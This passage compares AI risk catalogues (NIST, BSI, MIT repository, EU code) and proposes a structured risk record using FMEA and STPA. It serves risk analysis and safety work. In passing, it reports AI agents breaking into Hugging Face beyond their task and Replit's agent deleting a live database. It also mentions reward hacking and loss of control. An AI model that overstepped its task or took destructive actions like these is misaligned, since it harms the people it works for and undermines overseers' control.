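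NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) describes twelve risks of generative AI and suggests actions for managing them. This generative AI profile is voluntary. NIST prepared it with a public working group and publishes it separately from its taxonomy of attacks. The risks are broad themes. "Human-AI Configuration", for example, covers overreliance, emotional attachment, unreasonable distrust of a system and treating it like a person. In April 2026, NIST's publications page still offered the July 2024 version.

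NIST limits the profile to risks that already have some empirical evidence, but it doesn't apply this rule strictly. The first of the twelve risks is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which NIST describes as something AI may provide in the future. The research it cites on biological threats found that language models added little to what a search engine could offer. The possible severity of this risk is a good reason to include it, but severity isn't the criterion NIST gives.

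*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) is a catalogue for people who draft technical standards and codes of practice. It is in the public domain so that anyone can copy an entry straight into a standard. Each entry is either a measure for managing risk or a "risk source", which is anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination. A risk source may be a technical fault, something a user does or fails to do, or a safety measure that doesn't work as intended. Gipiškis and colleagues intend the catalogue as a checklist for engineers and warn that it isn't exhaustive.

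IBM's AI Risk Atlas, part of the documentation for its watsonx software, is for businesses deciding which risks to check before they use a model. IBM defines each risk and explains why it matters, often with an example from the news. It groups the risks by whether the problem lies in the training data, the input, the output or a non-technical matter such as governance. It also marks whether generative AI created the risk or made an older one worse. IBM revises the atlas online and has added risks specific to agents.

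The largest collection, the MIT AI Risk Repository, brings together existing lists of AI risks to make them comparable. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe how they built it in *The AI risk repository*. They found 17,288 records, screened 7,945 of them with software that puts the most promising first, and kept 43 documents. Experts' recommendations led to another 31. The researchers then extracted every category and subcategory of risk from the 74 documents, which gave 1,725 entries. For example, a document with the heading "privacy risks" and a subheading about leaking sensitive information can contribute two entries.

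The first release of the MIT AI Risk Repository, by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), had 777 risks from 43 taxonomies. The latest, Version 4, added nine frameworks on 4 December 2025, according to McCarron's *New Updates to the MIT AI Risk Repository*. The number of entries has more than doubled in under two years because the researchers added more documents, and the newer ones have more headings on average. The increase therefore isn't evidence that AI became more dangerous.

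Slattery and colleagues sort the entries using two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI causes the risk, whether the outcome is intended, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven subject areas with 24 subdomains. For each taxonomy, they started from an existing scheme, tried to fit the entries into it, and changed it where they didn't fit.

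### Where five failures appear

The table shows where five failures that need no attacker appear in three of these catalogues, with each catalogue's exact names. "No separate entry" means only that the failure has no heading of its own. The MIT column covers the 24 subdomains, not the 1,725 entries sorted into them.

| Failure | BSI | NIST profile | MIT subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive pollution | Self-reinforcing Effects and Model Collapse | Within Harmful Bias or Homogenization | No separate entry |
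| Improper use | No separate entry | No separate entry, but "unsafe repurposing" is named as a source of risk | Within Overreliance and unsafe use |
| Overreliance | Automation Bias | Within Human-AI Configuration | Overreliance and unsafe use |
| Agents exceeding instructions | Within Incorrect Response to Inputs | No separate entry | Within AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values |
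| Correlated errors | No separate entry | Within Harmful Bias or Homogenization; also "algorithmic monocultures" in a passage on scope | No separate entry |

Only overreliance clearly appears in all three catalogues, under a different name in each. The BSI lists only two countermeasures for it, explainability and raising users' awareness. In the experiments on overreliance, neither explanations nor disclaimers reliably helped people tell good answers from bad. Showing sources did help, and the BSI counts that as part of explainability.

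The BSI has a separate entry for recursive pollution, but Alt and colleagues define model collapse there in an unusual way, as what happens when some data points are too common in the training data and the output becomes repetitive, one-sided or incoherent. They expect the problem to grow as more AI-generated text reaches the web. A developer who followed the BSI's definition would look for duplicates and might not notice that a rare side effect had disappeared. NIST's account is closer to the research, because it describes data points vanishing from a model's output after too much training on synthetic data. But NIST discusses this under bias, so a company that gives each risk to a different team might assign model collapse to people who have no say over the training data.

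Improper use is easy to miss in the BSI's scheme. A clinic that offers patients an untested chatbot would come under "proper use" because it means no harm, but none of the nine entries there describes its mistake. The closest match is advice, listed as a countermeasure, that buyers ask what purposes a model is suitable for. The MIT subdomain covers inappropriate use in critical situations, such as a medical emergency, but combines it with overreliance. These are separate failures, since a clinic can choose an unsuitable chatbot even if its patients doubt every answer. IBM's atlas lists them separately as "improper usage" and "over- or under-reliance". It also has an entry called "improper retraining", for models retrained on bad output that nobody has properly checked.

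The best heading for an agent's failure depends on what went wrong. The BSI mentions unwanted purchases and deleted emails in an entry about models that misunderstand their input. That entry fits an assistant that misreads a request, but not the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which recognised that the attack was outside their task. The MIT subdomain fits those agents better because it includes reward hacking, but an agent that deletes a database by mistake belongs under "Lack of capability or robustness". Gipiškis and colleagues devote a part of their catalogue to agency, with headings for goal-directedness, deception, situational awareness, self-proliferation and persuasion.

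Of the three, only NIST deals directly with correlated errors. It warns that a foundation model can become a single point of failure for the systems built on it, and that organisations which rely on the same algorithm for hiring or lending may all fail together. The BSI's closest entry, on dependence on a model's developer or operator, concerns one customer who can't control whether the model stays available or how it changes. The MIT subdomain on multi-agent risks covers failures that spread between systems as they interact, but ten employers using the same algorithm can reject the same candidate without their systems interacting.

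Gaps like these are common. Slattery and colleagues found that documents covered an average of eight of their 24 subdomains, with a range of one to 20. Only 7% of the documents covered multi-agent risks. A list written for a single organisation will tend to leave out harms that are visible only by comparing several organisations.

### What the MIT percentages count

Of the 1,725 entries, 1,480 contained enough information for Slattery and colleagues to code their causes.

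| Question | First answer | Second answer | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what causes the risk? | AI: 42% | Human: 38% | 21% |
| Is the outcome intended? | Intended: 35% | Unintended: 35% | 30% |
| When does it arise? | Before deployment: 13% | After deployment: 62% | 25% |

(The figure for human causes is 37% in another passage, and the 30% is what remains after the other two answers.)

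These shares measure how often risks appear in published lists, not how much harm they cause. If 40 documents list AI-assisted weapons and two list model collapse, the ratio of 20 to 1 reflects only how often the writers thought each one worth including. A document with 100 headings also has ten times the weight of one with ten. The repository leaves out documents about a single category of risk, so dozens of careful papers on recursive training would add nothing to the totals. Slattery and colleagues say they couldn't capture likelihood or severity.

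The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository, keeps reported incidents and an expert survey on severity in separate collections. Its *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* describes a newer tool that displays risks, incidents and governance documents side by side. This makes it easier to see which risks worry writers but rarely appear in incident reports, though those reports have large gaps.

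A risk can also be "intended" without being malicious. The causal taxonomy counts a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. A company that knowingly trains a model on people's photographs without asking them creates an intentional risk under that definition, although it attacks nobody. The goal can also belong to an AI system. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in pursuit of a goal, so a coder could reasonably record an AI cause and an intended outcome. The 35% therefore doesn't measure the share of listed risks that involve a human attacker.

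Whether a risk is classified as caused by humans or by AI depends on how far back the coder traces its causes. When Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, the AI performed the deletion, but people had given it access to live data. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators might address human-caused risks with training requirements and AI-caused risks with technical standards. That seems too simple, because the remedy for the deletion was an access restriction that a person had to set up. They acknowledge that many "AI risks" require people to act during design, development or governance, and that their scheme simplifies cases where humans and AI interact. They have not tested whether outside coders would classify the same risks in the same way.

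### Causes, events and harms

The catalogues also differ because their entries describe different points in a chain of events. Gipiškis and colleagues mainly list sources of risk, which come before any harm. NIST labels each risk by its "outcome, object, or source", so its twelve entries are of different kinds. "Confabulation", its term for hallucination, is an event, "Environmental Impacts" is a harm, and "Intellectual Property" is something that can be harmed.

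Suppose a chatbot invents the claim that two medicines are safe together. A website publishes the claim, and a developer trains a new model on the page. A pharmacist who uses the new model believes its answer, and a patient falls ill.

| Step | Nearest BSI entry | Nearest NIST entry |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot invents the claim | Lack of Output Quality | Confabulation |
| A website publishes it without checking | Automation Bias | Information Integrity |
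| A developer trains a new model on the page | Self-reinforcing Effects and Model Collapse | Value Chain and Component Integration |
| A pharmacist accepts the new model's answer | Automation Bias | Human-AI Configuration |
| A patient falls ill | None | None |

This chain involves three of the BSI's risks and four of NIST's. An incident database would probably record it once, if at all, and would start with the illness, which has no heading in either catalogue. The choice of entries is also debatable, since the third step could just as well go under NIST's "Harmful Bias or Homogenization", where NIST discusses model collapse.

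Grouping the entries doesn't solve the problem. NIST suggests three possible groups (malfunctions, misuse by humans, and risks to society) and puts data privacy in all of them. It places "Human-AI Configuration" under misuse, which puts a patient's excessive trust in a chatbot in the same group as someone's wish to build a weapon. Slattery and colleagues describe their domains as a classification by effects, but they include "Competitive dynamics", in which companies race to release unsafe systems, and that is a cause.

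Catalogues can also use the same word for different risks. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" may refer to a model leaking its training data or to people's freedom from government surveillance. "Pollution" is ambiguous too. The MIT subdomain called "Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality" is about personalised misinformation that shows people only what they already believe. A developer worried about flawed model output in training data could search for "pollution", find this subdomain, and wrongly conclude that it covers that problem.

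A mixed list can still make a good checklist, because a reviewer who overlooks a cause may notice the harm it leads to and work backwards. But the number of entries is nearly meaningless as a measure of coverage. BIML's 81 risks are mostly places where a design can go wrong, while one of NIST's twelve themes may include several failures, so comparing the totals doesn't show which list is more complete.

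### Four risks chosen for their severity

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is deliberately short. It helps companies that make general-purpose models comply with the AI Act, and its safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk". Gipiškis and colleagues explain that systemic risks threaten such things as public health, safety or fundamental rights, and that their harms can spread rapidly from one product to others. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

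The code names four risks that every such company must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning help with attacks on computer systems
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The four risks are a minimum, because companies must also look for other systemic risks in their own models. A short list lets them examine each risk in depth. Choosing risks by severity makes sense when a single failure could kill many people, as with biological weapons, because companies should not wait for incident data on such a risk.

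Of the five failures compared above, only agents that exceed their instructions clearly fit here, under loss of control or, if they break into something, cyber offence. Improper use and recursive pollution aren't among the four. Correlated errors might count as systemic under the Act's broad definition, because a flaw in one widely used model can affect many products. But a company would have to identify that risk for itself, which would be difficult because it can test its own model but can't easily see whether its customers' other suppliers make the same mistakes.

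## How could a complete catalogue be structured?

The EU's code calls for companies to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names, and a list of known risks is only a start. Safety engineers have methods for finding possible failures before they happen. Two of them, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), could help fill gaps in a catalogue, and STPA also offers a way to organise the catalogue's entries.

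### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) since the 1940s, at first for military equipment. An analyst breaks a system into parts, or a process into steps, and asks how each one could fail. For each failure mode, the analyst records its effect, its cause and any existing way to detect it.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) tried this on image generators in *Beyond the ML Model*. They examined six filtering steps that developers use to prepare training data, such as removing adult content and text that isn't in English. For each step, they asked whether the filter could stop working, work only partly, remove too much or do something unintended, and they found 22 failure modes. Many were familiar, but one was new as far as they knew. A filter that removes foreign words may also remove recent English words, or words that only certain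 social groups use, and the finished model could then work badly for artists from those groups.

FMEA is less useful when every part does its job and harm follows anyway. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when car ferries in Washington State came to a standstill because rental cars wouldn't start on arrival. No part of any car had failed, but the rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, as cars on a ferry do.

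*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the same idea to AI, where each system may operate as its developers trained it to and still contribute to a hazard. Recursive pollution can also happen while everything works as usual. A chatbot produces likely text, a website publishes it, and a developer collects web pages.

### System-theoretic process analysis

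STPA begins with the damage that people want to avoid, and then has four steps:

1. Analysts list the losses, such as a patient's injury, and the conditions that could lead to them, which they call hazards.
2. They draw a map of who or what controls what, and what information each controller gets back.
3. They take each action on the map and ask when it could lead to a hazard.
4. They work out why a controller might act that way, for instance because it has a false picture of the situation.

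In the third step, the analyst looks for actions that could be unsafe in any of four ways. The controller doesn't take the action when it should, takes it when it shouldn't, takes it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon. The analyst also has to state the context, because a command to brake is right when a plane is landing and dangerous when it is taking off.

Leveson and Thomas warn against two common mistakes in describing an unsafe action. One is to give its result ("brakes, causing a collision") instead of its context. The other is to include its cause ("brakes because it wrongly believes the plane is landing"). Avoiding both mistakes keeps the cause, the event and the damage separate, which many risk catalogues fail to do.

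When Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to the same preparation of training data, they again found 22 problems, including the filter that removes new English words. They also found problems between teams. For example, the team that sets the filtering requirements may deliver them too late for the engineers to use. An analyst who looked only at the filters would miss this problem because no filter is at fault.

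The researchers repeated both analyses for two later stages, building the product and using it, and each method produced 47 entries in total. Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA has found everything the older methods found and much more, at lower cost. Their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for details, and they have an obvious interest in the method. The equal totals for image generators don't support a large advantage, but they aren't strong evidence against one. The researchers call their work a proof of concept, none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and nobody knows how many problems both methods missed.

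*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to a sepsis warning system for premature babies, an algorithm that sets insulin doses, and image generators. The basic steps still worked, but AI complicated some of them. If a hospital requires doctors to act on every warning, the warning system effectively controls the doctors, even though its makers describe it as an aid. AI systems also change after the analysis, and an update or a new use may make the safeguards inadequate.

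### The signal missing from recursive pollution

Rismani and colleagues found the same gap in all three cases, a lack of feedback between teams responsible for different parts of development. For example, model developers often use a dataset that another group put together, and the two groups have no contact. The gap is wider when the data come from the open web, where the people who publish a page may not know that it contains a chatbot's mistake.

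An STPA of recursive pollution could start with the loss of someone's health after bad advice. The hazard is a training set that contains flawed model output nobody has identified. The controller is the developer's data team, which chooses the pages for the training set. The team can see each page's text and address, and perhaps a detector's score, but it gets no reliable signal of which text is machine-made and knows even less about which text is wrong.

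| Kind of unsafe action | What the data team does | When this is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Adds new pages without checking them | The pages repeat a chatbot's errors |
| Harmful | Deletes every page that a detector flags | Some are the only human accounts of a rare side effect |
| Mistimed | Checks the pages after training the model | The model has already learned from them |
| Wrong duration | Keeps using an old detector | Newer models write text that it doesn't recognise |

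Analysts turn each unsafe action into a rule by reversing it. The top row becomes the rule that the data team must check new pages for chatbots' errors before adding them. But even a careful team can't follow this rule reliably without the missing signal. Either someone else must supply it, such as publishers who label machine-made text, or the team needs a method that works without it. For example, the team could keep its older archives, or check claims about medicines against a reliable database, whoever wrote them.

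An FMEA of the detector would probably lead to a demand for a more accurate one. Greater accuracy would help, but even a perfect detector would pass a page where a person had repeated a chatbot's error in their own words.

STPA is also limited here, because its analysts draw a boundary around what the people in charge can control. Rismani and colleagues compare this to builders on a roof, who can put up a safety fence there but not on the house next door. An analyst can add millions of web publishers to the map, but the developer still has no authority over them.

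### One record, separate fields

Existing catalogues often mix causes, events and harms in one list. A catalogue could instead keep them in separate fields of one record, and add fields for the other information a reader needs to act. Existing schemes already contain most of these parts.

| Field | What it records | Where something similar exists |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The condition or decision that makes the failure possible | Risk sources in the catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues |
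| Event | What goes wrong | Unsafe actions in STPA |
| Harm | The damage that follows | Harms coded by Li and colleagues |
| Actor | The AI system that acted and the organisation that ran it | MIT's causal taxonomy, which records a human or an AI |
| Intent | Whether anyone meant to cause the event or the harm | MIT's causal taxonomy |
| Life-cycle stage | When the cause, the event and the harm arise | MIT's causal taxonomy and NIST's taxonomy of attacks |
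| People harmed | Users, other individuals, communities or society | Li and colleagues' incident study |
| Evidence | Theory, experiments or real incidents, with dates | Maturity grades in MITRE ATLAS |
| Safeguards | Measures that lower the risk, and how well they work | Measures in Gipiškis and colleagues' catalogue |
| Responsible party | Who could prevent the failure and who should answer for it | Accountability chains in the STPA work by Rismani and colleagues |

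The actor field has two parts, one for the model that acted and one for whoever ran it. Intent also needs two answers, because someone can intend the event without intending harm.

Gipiškis and colleagues have two good ideas for the catalogue's safeguards field. They mark a measure as experimental when little is known about its drawbacks, and they accept that a measure can itself create risk, as when a filter deletes the only human account of a side effect. They also describe each measure without saying when to use it, so two regulators could share a description of watermarking even if they disagree about whether to require it.

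### Two completed records

The records below use the clinic and the drug interactions from earlier examples.

| Field | Recursive pollution | Improper use |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Flawed model output returns to the data that later models learn from | People use a system, without intent to harm, for a job it wasn't designed or tested for |
| Cause | A developer has no reliable signal of which web text is machine-made or wrong | A clinic offers patients a general chatbot without testing it on their questions |
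| Event | A new model learns a false claim about two medicines, or no longer mentions a rare side effect | A patient leaves out a symptom, gets bad advice and follows it |
| Harm | Someone takes an unsafe combination and falls ill | The patient gets the wrong treatment, or gets the right one too late |
| Actor | AI: the earlier model and the new one. Organisations: the website and the new model's developer | AI: the chatbot. Organisation: the clinic |
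| Intent | Nobody meant to pollute the data or harm anyone | The clinic chose to offer the chatbot but meant no harm |
| Life-cycle stage | Cause: data collection. Event: training. Harm: use | Cause: deployment. Event and harm: use |
| People harmed | Users of the new model and people they advise, especially on rare subjects | Patients |
| Evidence | Experiments and theory show how it works. Nobody has shown that accidental pollution made a public model worse | In a randomised study with invented cases, chatbot users did no better than people without one. The study didn't measure injuries |
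| Safeguards | Keep older data, check claims against reliable sources, label machine-made text | Test with real patients, limit the questions, send patients to a trusted website |
| Responsible party | The developer for choosing and checking its data; the website for what it publishes | The clinic for its decision; the chatbot's developer for its claims and for failures it knew about |
| Linked records | Often follows hallucination; can lead to overreliance and further hallucination | Makes hallucination and overreliance more dangerous |

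The harms are illustrations rather than documented cases, which is one reason to have a separate evidence field. Both records end with a sick patient, but the experiments on recursive pollution examined only its effects on the model, so the path from the training data to the patient is still a guess.

The catalogue needs to allow more than one stage for each risk. MIT's causal taxonomy has a coder choose between before and after deployment, but recursive pollution involves both. Developers are still training a new model when they collect text for it from a chatbot that people are already using.

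### Links between records

Catalogues that list risks separately can't easily show how one failure leads to another. A linked catalogue would treat the earlier example, in which a chatbot's false claim about two medicines led to a patient's illness, as one incident with four records: hallucination, unchecked publication, recursive pollution and overreliance. Only overreliance has to lead directly to the illness. An analyst could count the incident once and still find it under each failure.

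Links also help people decide where to break a chain. Suppose chatbots invent 1,000 such claims. Websites publish 20% of them, a new model learns 10% of those, and pharmacists accept half of the ones it learns. Ten false claims then reach patients. Halving any of the three shares would reduce this to five, so the best place to act is wherever halving is easiest. Acting at the last step has a further advantage, because a pharmacist who checks the database will catch a false claim whether it came from pollution, poisoning or plain error.

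The calculation holds only if claims that pass one step are no more likely than others to pass the next. But a plausible claim about a rare combination of medicines may pass every step, so more than ten claims could reach patients.

But a catalogue with 100 records has 9,900 possible links from one record to another, and someone could find a plausible reason for most of them. Each link therefore needs its own evidence, or at least a note that it is a guess.

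### Would two people fill in the same record?

Before anyone relies on this design, they should test whether two people classify the same cases alike. The two would work separately, and someone would then compare their answers field by field.

Raw agreement can be misleading. Suppose each coder marks 90% of cases as having no intent to harm, and they give the same answer in 90% of cases. If they had answered at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, is

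κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here it gives (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 90% agreement here is less than halfway from chance to perfect.

Few studies have measured how well people agree when they label generative AI failures. Li and colleagues reached consensus on their 499 incidents, but that doesn't show how often the two coders disagreed at first. The closest thing to a measurement comes from the group's later survey, where specialists checked the labels on the 24 scenarios and three remained in dispute. Those specialists had seen the intended labels, so they might well have disagreed more if they had chosen labels themselves.

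Separate fields should reduce some disagreements between coders. If coders must choose one label for an invented court case, they may disagree about whether it is a hallucination or improper use. But they can easily agree that a chatbot invented the case (the event) and that a lawyer didn't check it (a cause).

People classifying failures will still disagree about how far back to trace a cause. A useful rule might be to record the nearest cause that someone could have changed. When Replit's agent deleted a database, for example, that cause would be the agent's access to live data.

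Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, reports that a formal way of writing the last step of an STPA made the analysis more rigorous and repeatable, and often caught flaws nobody had known about. But the formal method has more steps and takes longer to teach.

### Does every case have a place?

Testing a catalogue's coverage requires cases that weren't used to build it. Turing's old result, which researchers have used to study hallucination, can also estimate how likely the next incident is to be a new kind of failure. If a team sorts 200 new incidents by kind of failure and finds 10 kinds that appear only once, the chance that the next incident will be of a kind the team hasn't seen is about 10 in 200, or 5%.

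This estimate applies only to incidents like those in the sample. If the sample comes from news reports, the team can learn almost nothing from it about slow harms, because they rarely make the news. The team should therefore add difficult cases by hand.

Some failures are difficult to record, such as when ten employers reject the same candidate because they all use the same model. The event consists of all ten rejections, so one record has to cover the whole group. The responsible party is probably the vendor, which can see the results for every employer. But if the employers use ten different models that happen to make the same mistake, no vendor can see the pattern, and the record should leave the field for the responsible party empty. A regulator could then search for records with that field empty to find the risks that nobody is in a position to manage.

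### Does the record change a decision?

An accurate record can still be useless to a reader who can't act on it. The record on improper use includes a recommendation to test the chatbot with real patients, which could change what a clinic does, since a manager might otherwise have trusted the chatbot's exam scores. The record on recursive pollution would change little for the clinic, which can't inspect the training data, but a developer could act on it by keeping older archives.

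In a fair test, researchers would give several teams the same system design with known flaws. Half of the teams, chosen at random, would also get the catalogue, and the researchers would compare how many flaws each half found and fixed.

Companies may want results like these before they change how they work. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies who assess the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewees strongly agreed that FMEA and STPA would bring useful structure, but they wanted concrete evidence that STPA works before exploring it. Some also described organisational problems that no record can fix. It was often unclear who was responsible for a component, and the team that assessed a risk might have no power to act on its findings.

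### Ranking the risks

Many FMEA users rank failures by a risk priority number. They score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores. Suppose a team scores the two completed records as follows (the scores are invented):

| Risk | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive pollution | 7 | 4 | 8 | 224 |
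| Improper use | 9 | 5 | 5 | 225 |

The products, 224 and 225, are almost equal, but they don't show how the dangers differ or how to respond to each. Improper use is more severe and slightly more common, while recursive pollution is much harder to notice. The clinic should test the chatbot or not offer it at all. The developer most needs a better way to detect bad data.

The one-point difference is also meaningless. If another team member gave recursive pollution a 7 for detection, its product would fall to 196. If they instead changed only the severity score, to 8, the product would rise to 256.

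More fundamentally, the scores are ranks, not quantities. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Scores of 10, 2 and 5 have a product of 100, and so do scores of 5, 5 and 4. But if each point on a scale stood for a tenfold increase, the first combination would be 1,000 times as bad as the second. The formula also gives many unlike risks the same result, because the 1,000 possible combinations of scores have only 120 different products.

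Even the direction of a scale can cause confusion. Rismani and colleagues' 2023 study gives high detection scores to failures that are hard to notice, as the formula requires. Their 2022 paper describes the scale the other way round, so a team that followed it would prioritize the failures it was most likely to catch.

Often the frequency is unknown. One researcher told Rismani and colleagues, "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely." If the frequency of recursive pollution could be rated anywhere from 1 to 9, its product could be anywhere from 56 to 504, so the team has no basis for ranking it above or below improper use.

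STPA avoids the problem by leaving likelihood out. Leveson and Thomas call it a worst-case method, and its analysts list an unsafe action even if a safeguard already exists. This makes sense while engineers are still designing a system and can change it easily. But a clinic that can afford only one new safeguard still has to choose which risk to address.

The clinic would do better to keep the scores separate and to consider any risk of death or permanent injury on its own, however rare or common it is. If it has measurements, it can compare how much harm each safeguard would prevent. Suppose one risk injures 100 people a year and its safeguard would prevent 10% of those injuries, while another injures 40 and its safeguard would prevent 75%. If the safeguards cost the same, the clinic should address the smaller risk first, because that would prevent 30 injuries a year instead of 10. Without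 measurements, it can give a range and say that it can't rank the risks.

### Risks that nobody has thought of

The most obvious objection to a complete catalogue is that nobody can list an unknown risk. Leveson and Thomas call their four kinds of unsafe action "provably complete", but this means only that any unsafe action on the map will be one of the four. If the analyst leaves someone off the map, the analysis misses everything that person might do. For example, if an STPA of a clinic's chatbot left out patients' relatives, it would miss a daughter who types in her father's symptoms and gets one wrong.

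An "unclassified" category can help a catalogue account for new kinds of failure. Coders put an incident there when it fits nowhere else, and the editors look for patterns whenever the category grows. Without one, coders tend to force new failures under old headings, as they might have to do when an agent deletes a database. But the category can contain only failures that someone has noticed, and it will become useless if busy coders put every difficult case there.

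Versioning means giving each edition of the catalogue a number and keeping a history of what changed. A record should keep its identifier when its name changes, and editors should mark old records as retired instead of deleting them. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a risk has become more common or the editors have only moved a heading, as the German office did between editions of its guide.

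Records also become outdated when systems change. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes a rule that when an AI model's abilities outgrow its safeguards, the system must detect the mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. A catalogue could have a similar rule. The fields for evidence and safeguards would name the model versions that researchers tested, and a new version would prompt a review. But the review may come too late, because a version number doesn't show what a new model will do.

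### Long lists and different users

Another objection is that long lists become checklists that people tick without thinking. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that checklists make an engineer less likely to overlook something, which is surely true of short ones. But MIT's repository has 1,725 entries, and a reviewer who spent ten minutes on each would need about 290 hours.

The methods for finding new risks take time as well. The lead researcher in the 2023 study of image generators spent 10 to 12 hours on each of its six small analyses. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), participants only mapped the system, because the researchers considered a full STPA too complex for them. The researchers then used the maps for their own STPA. A clinic could divide the work the same way, since its nurses know how patients really use a chatbot but have no reason to learn a safety engineer's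 vocabulary.

Different views of the same records can make a long catalogue manageable. A view is a selection of records, sorted for a particular reader. The clinic might see 30 records about deployment and use, and leave the rest to developers. But a filter can hide important records. If the clinic looked only at those 30, it would miss recursive pollution, although its patients could suffer the effects. Views should therefore also show any record directly linked to one the reader has selected.

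No view can make people think about what they read. A tick shows that someone reached an entry, but not that they looked for the problem. An organisation can ask for a test result instead of a tick, but then it has to give staff time to run the test.

Views also partly address the complaint that one scheme can't suit everyone. Gipiškis and colleagues accept that their categories overlap and let readers choose a taxonomy that suits them. With separate fields, a developer could sort the records by life-cycle stage, a hospital manager by responsible party, and a regulator by the people harmed. All three would use the same definitions, so they could compare their counts.

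Sorting failures into categories can't settle a disagreement about what counts as harm. Rismani and colleagues' 2023 study listed an artist's choice of an image that might harm some viewers as a possible failure, but noted that some art is meant to provoke. Practitioners in the 2022 interviews asked how far they should protect their company's interests rather than those of users or society. A catalogue can record that an artist and an offended viewer judge the same picture differently, but someone still has to decide whether the image generator should produce it.
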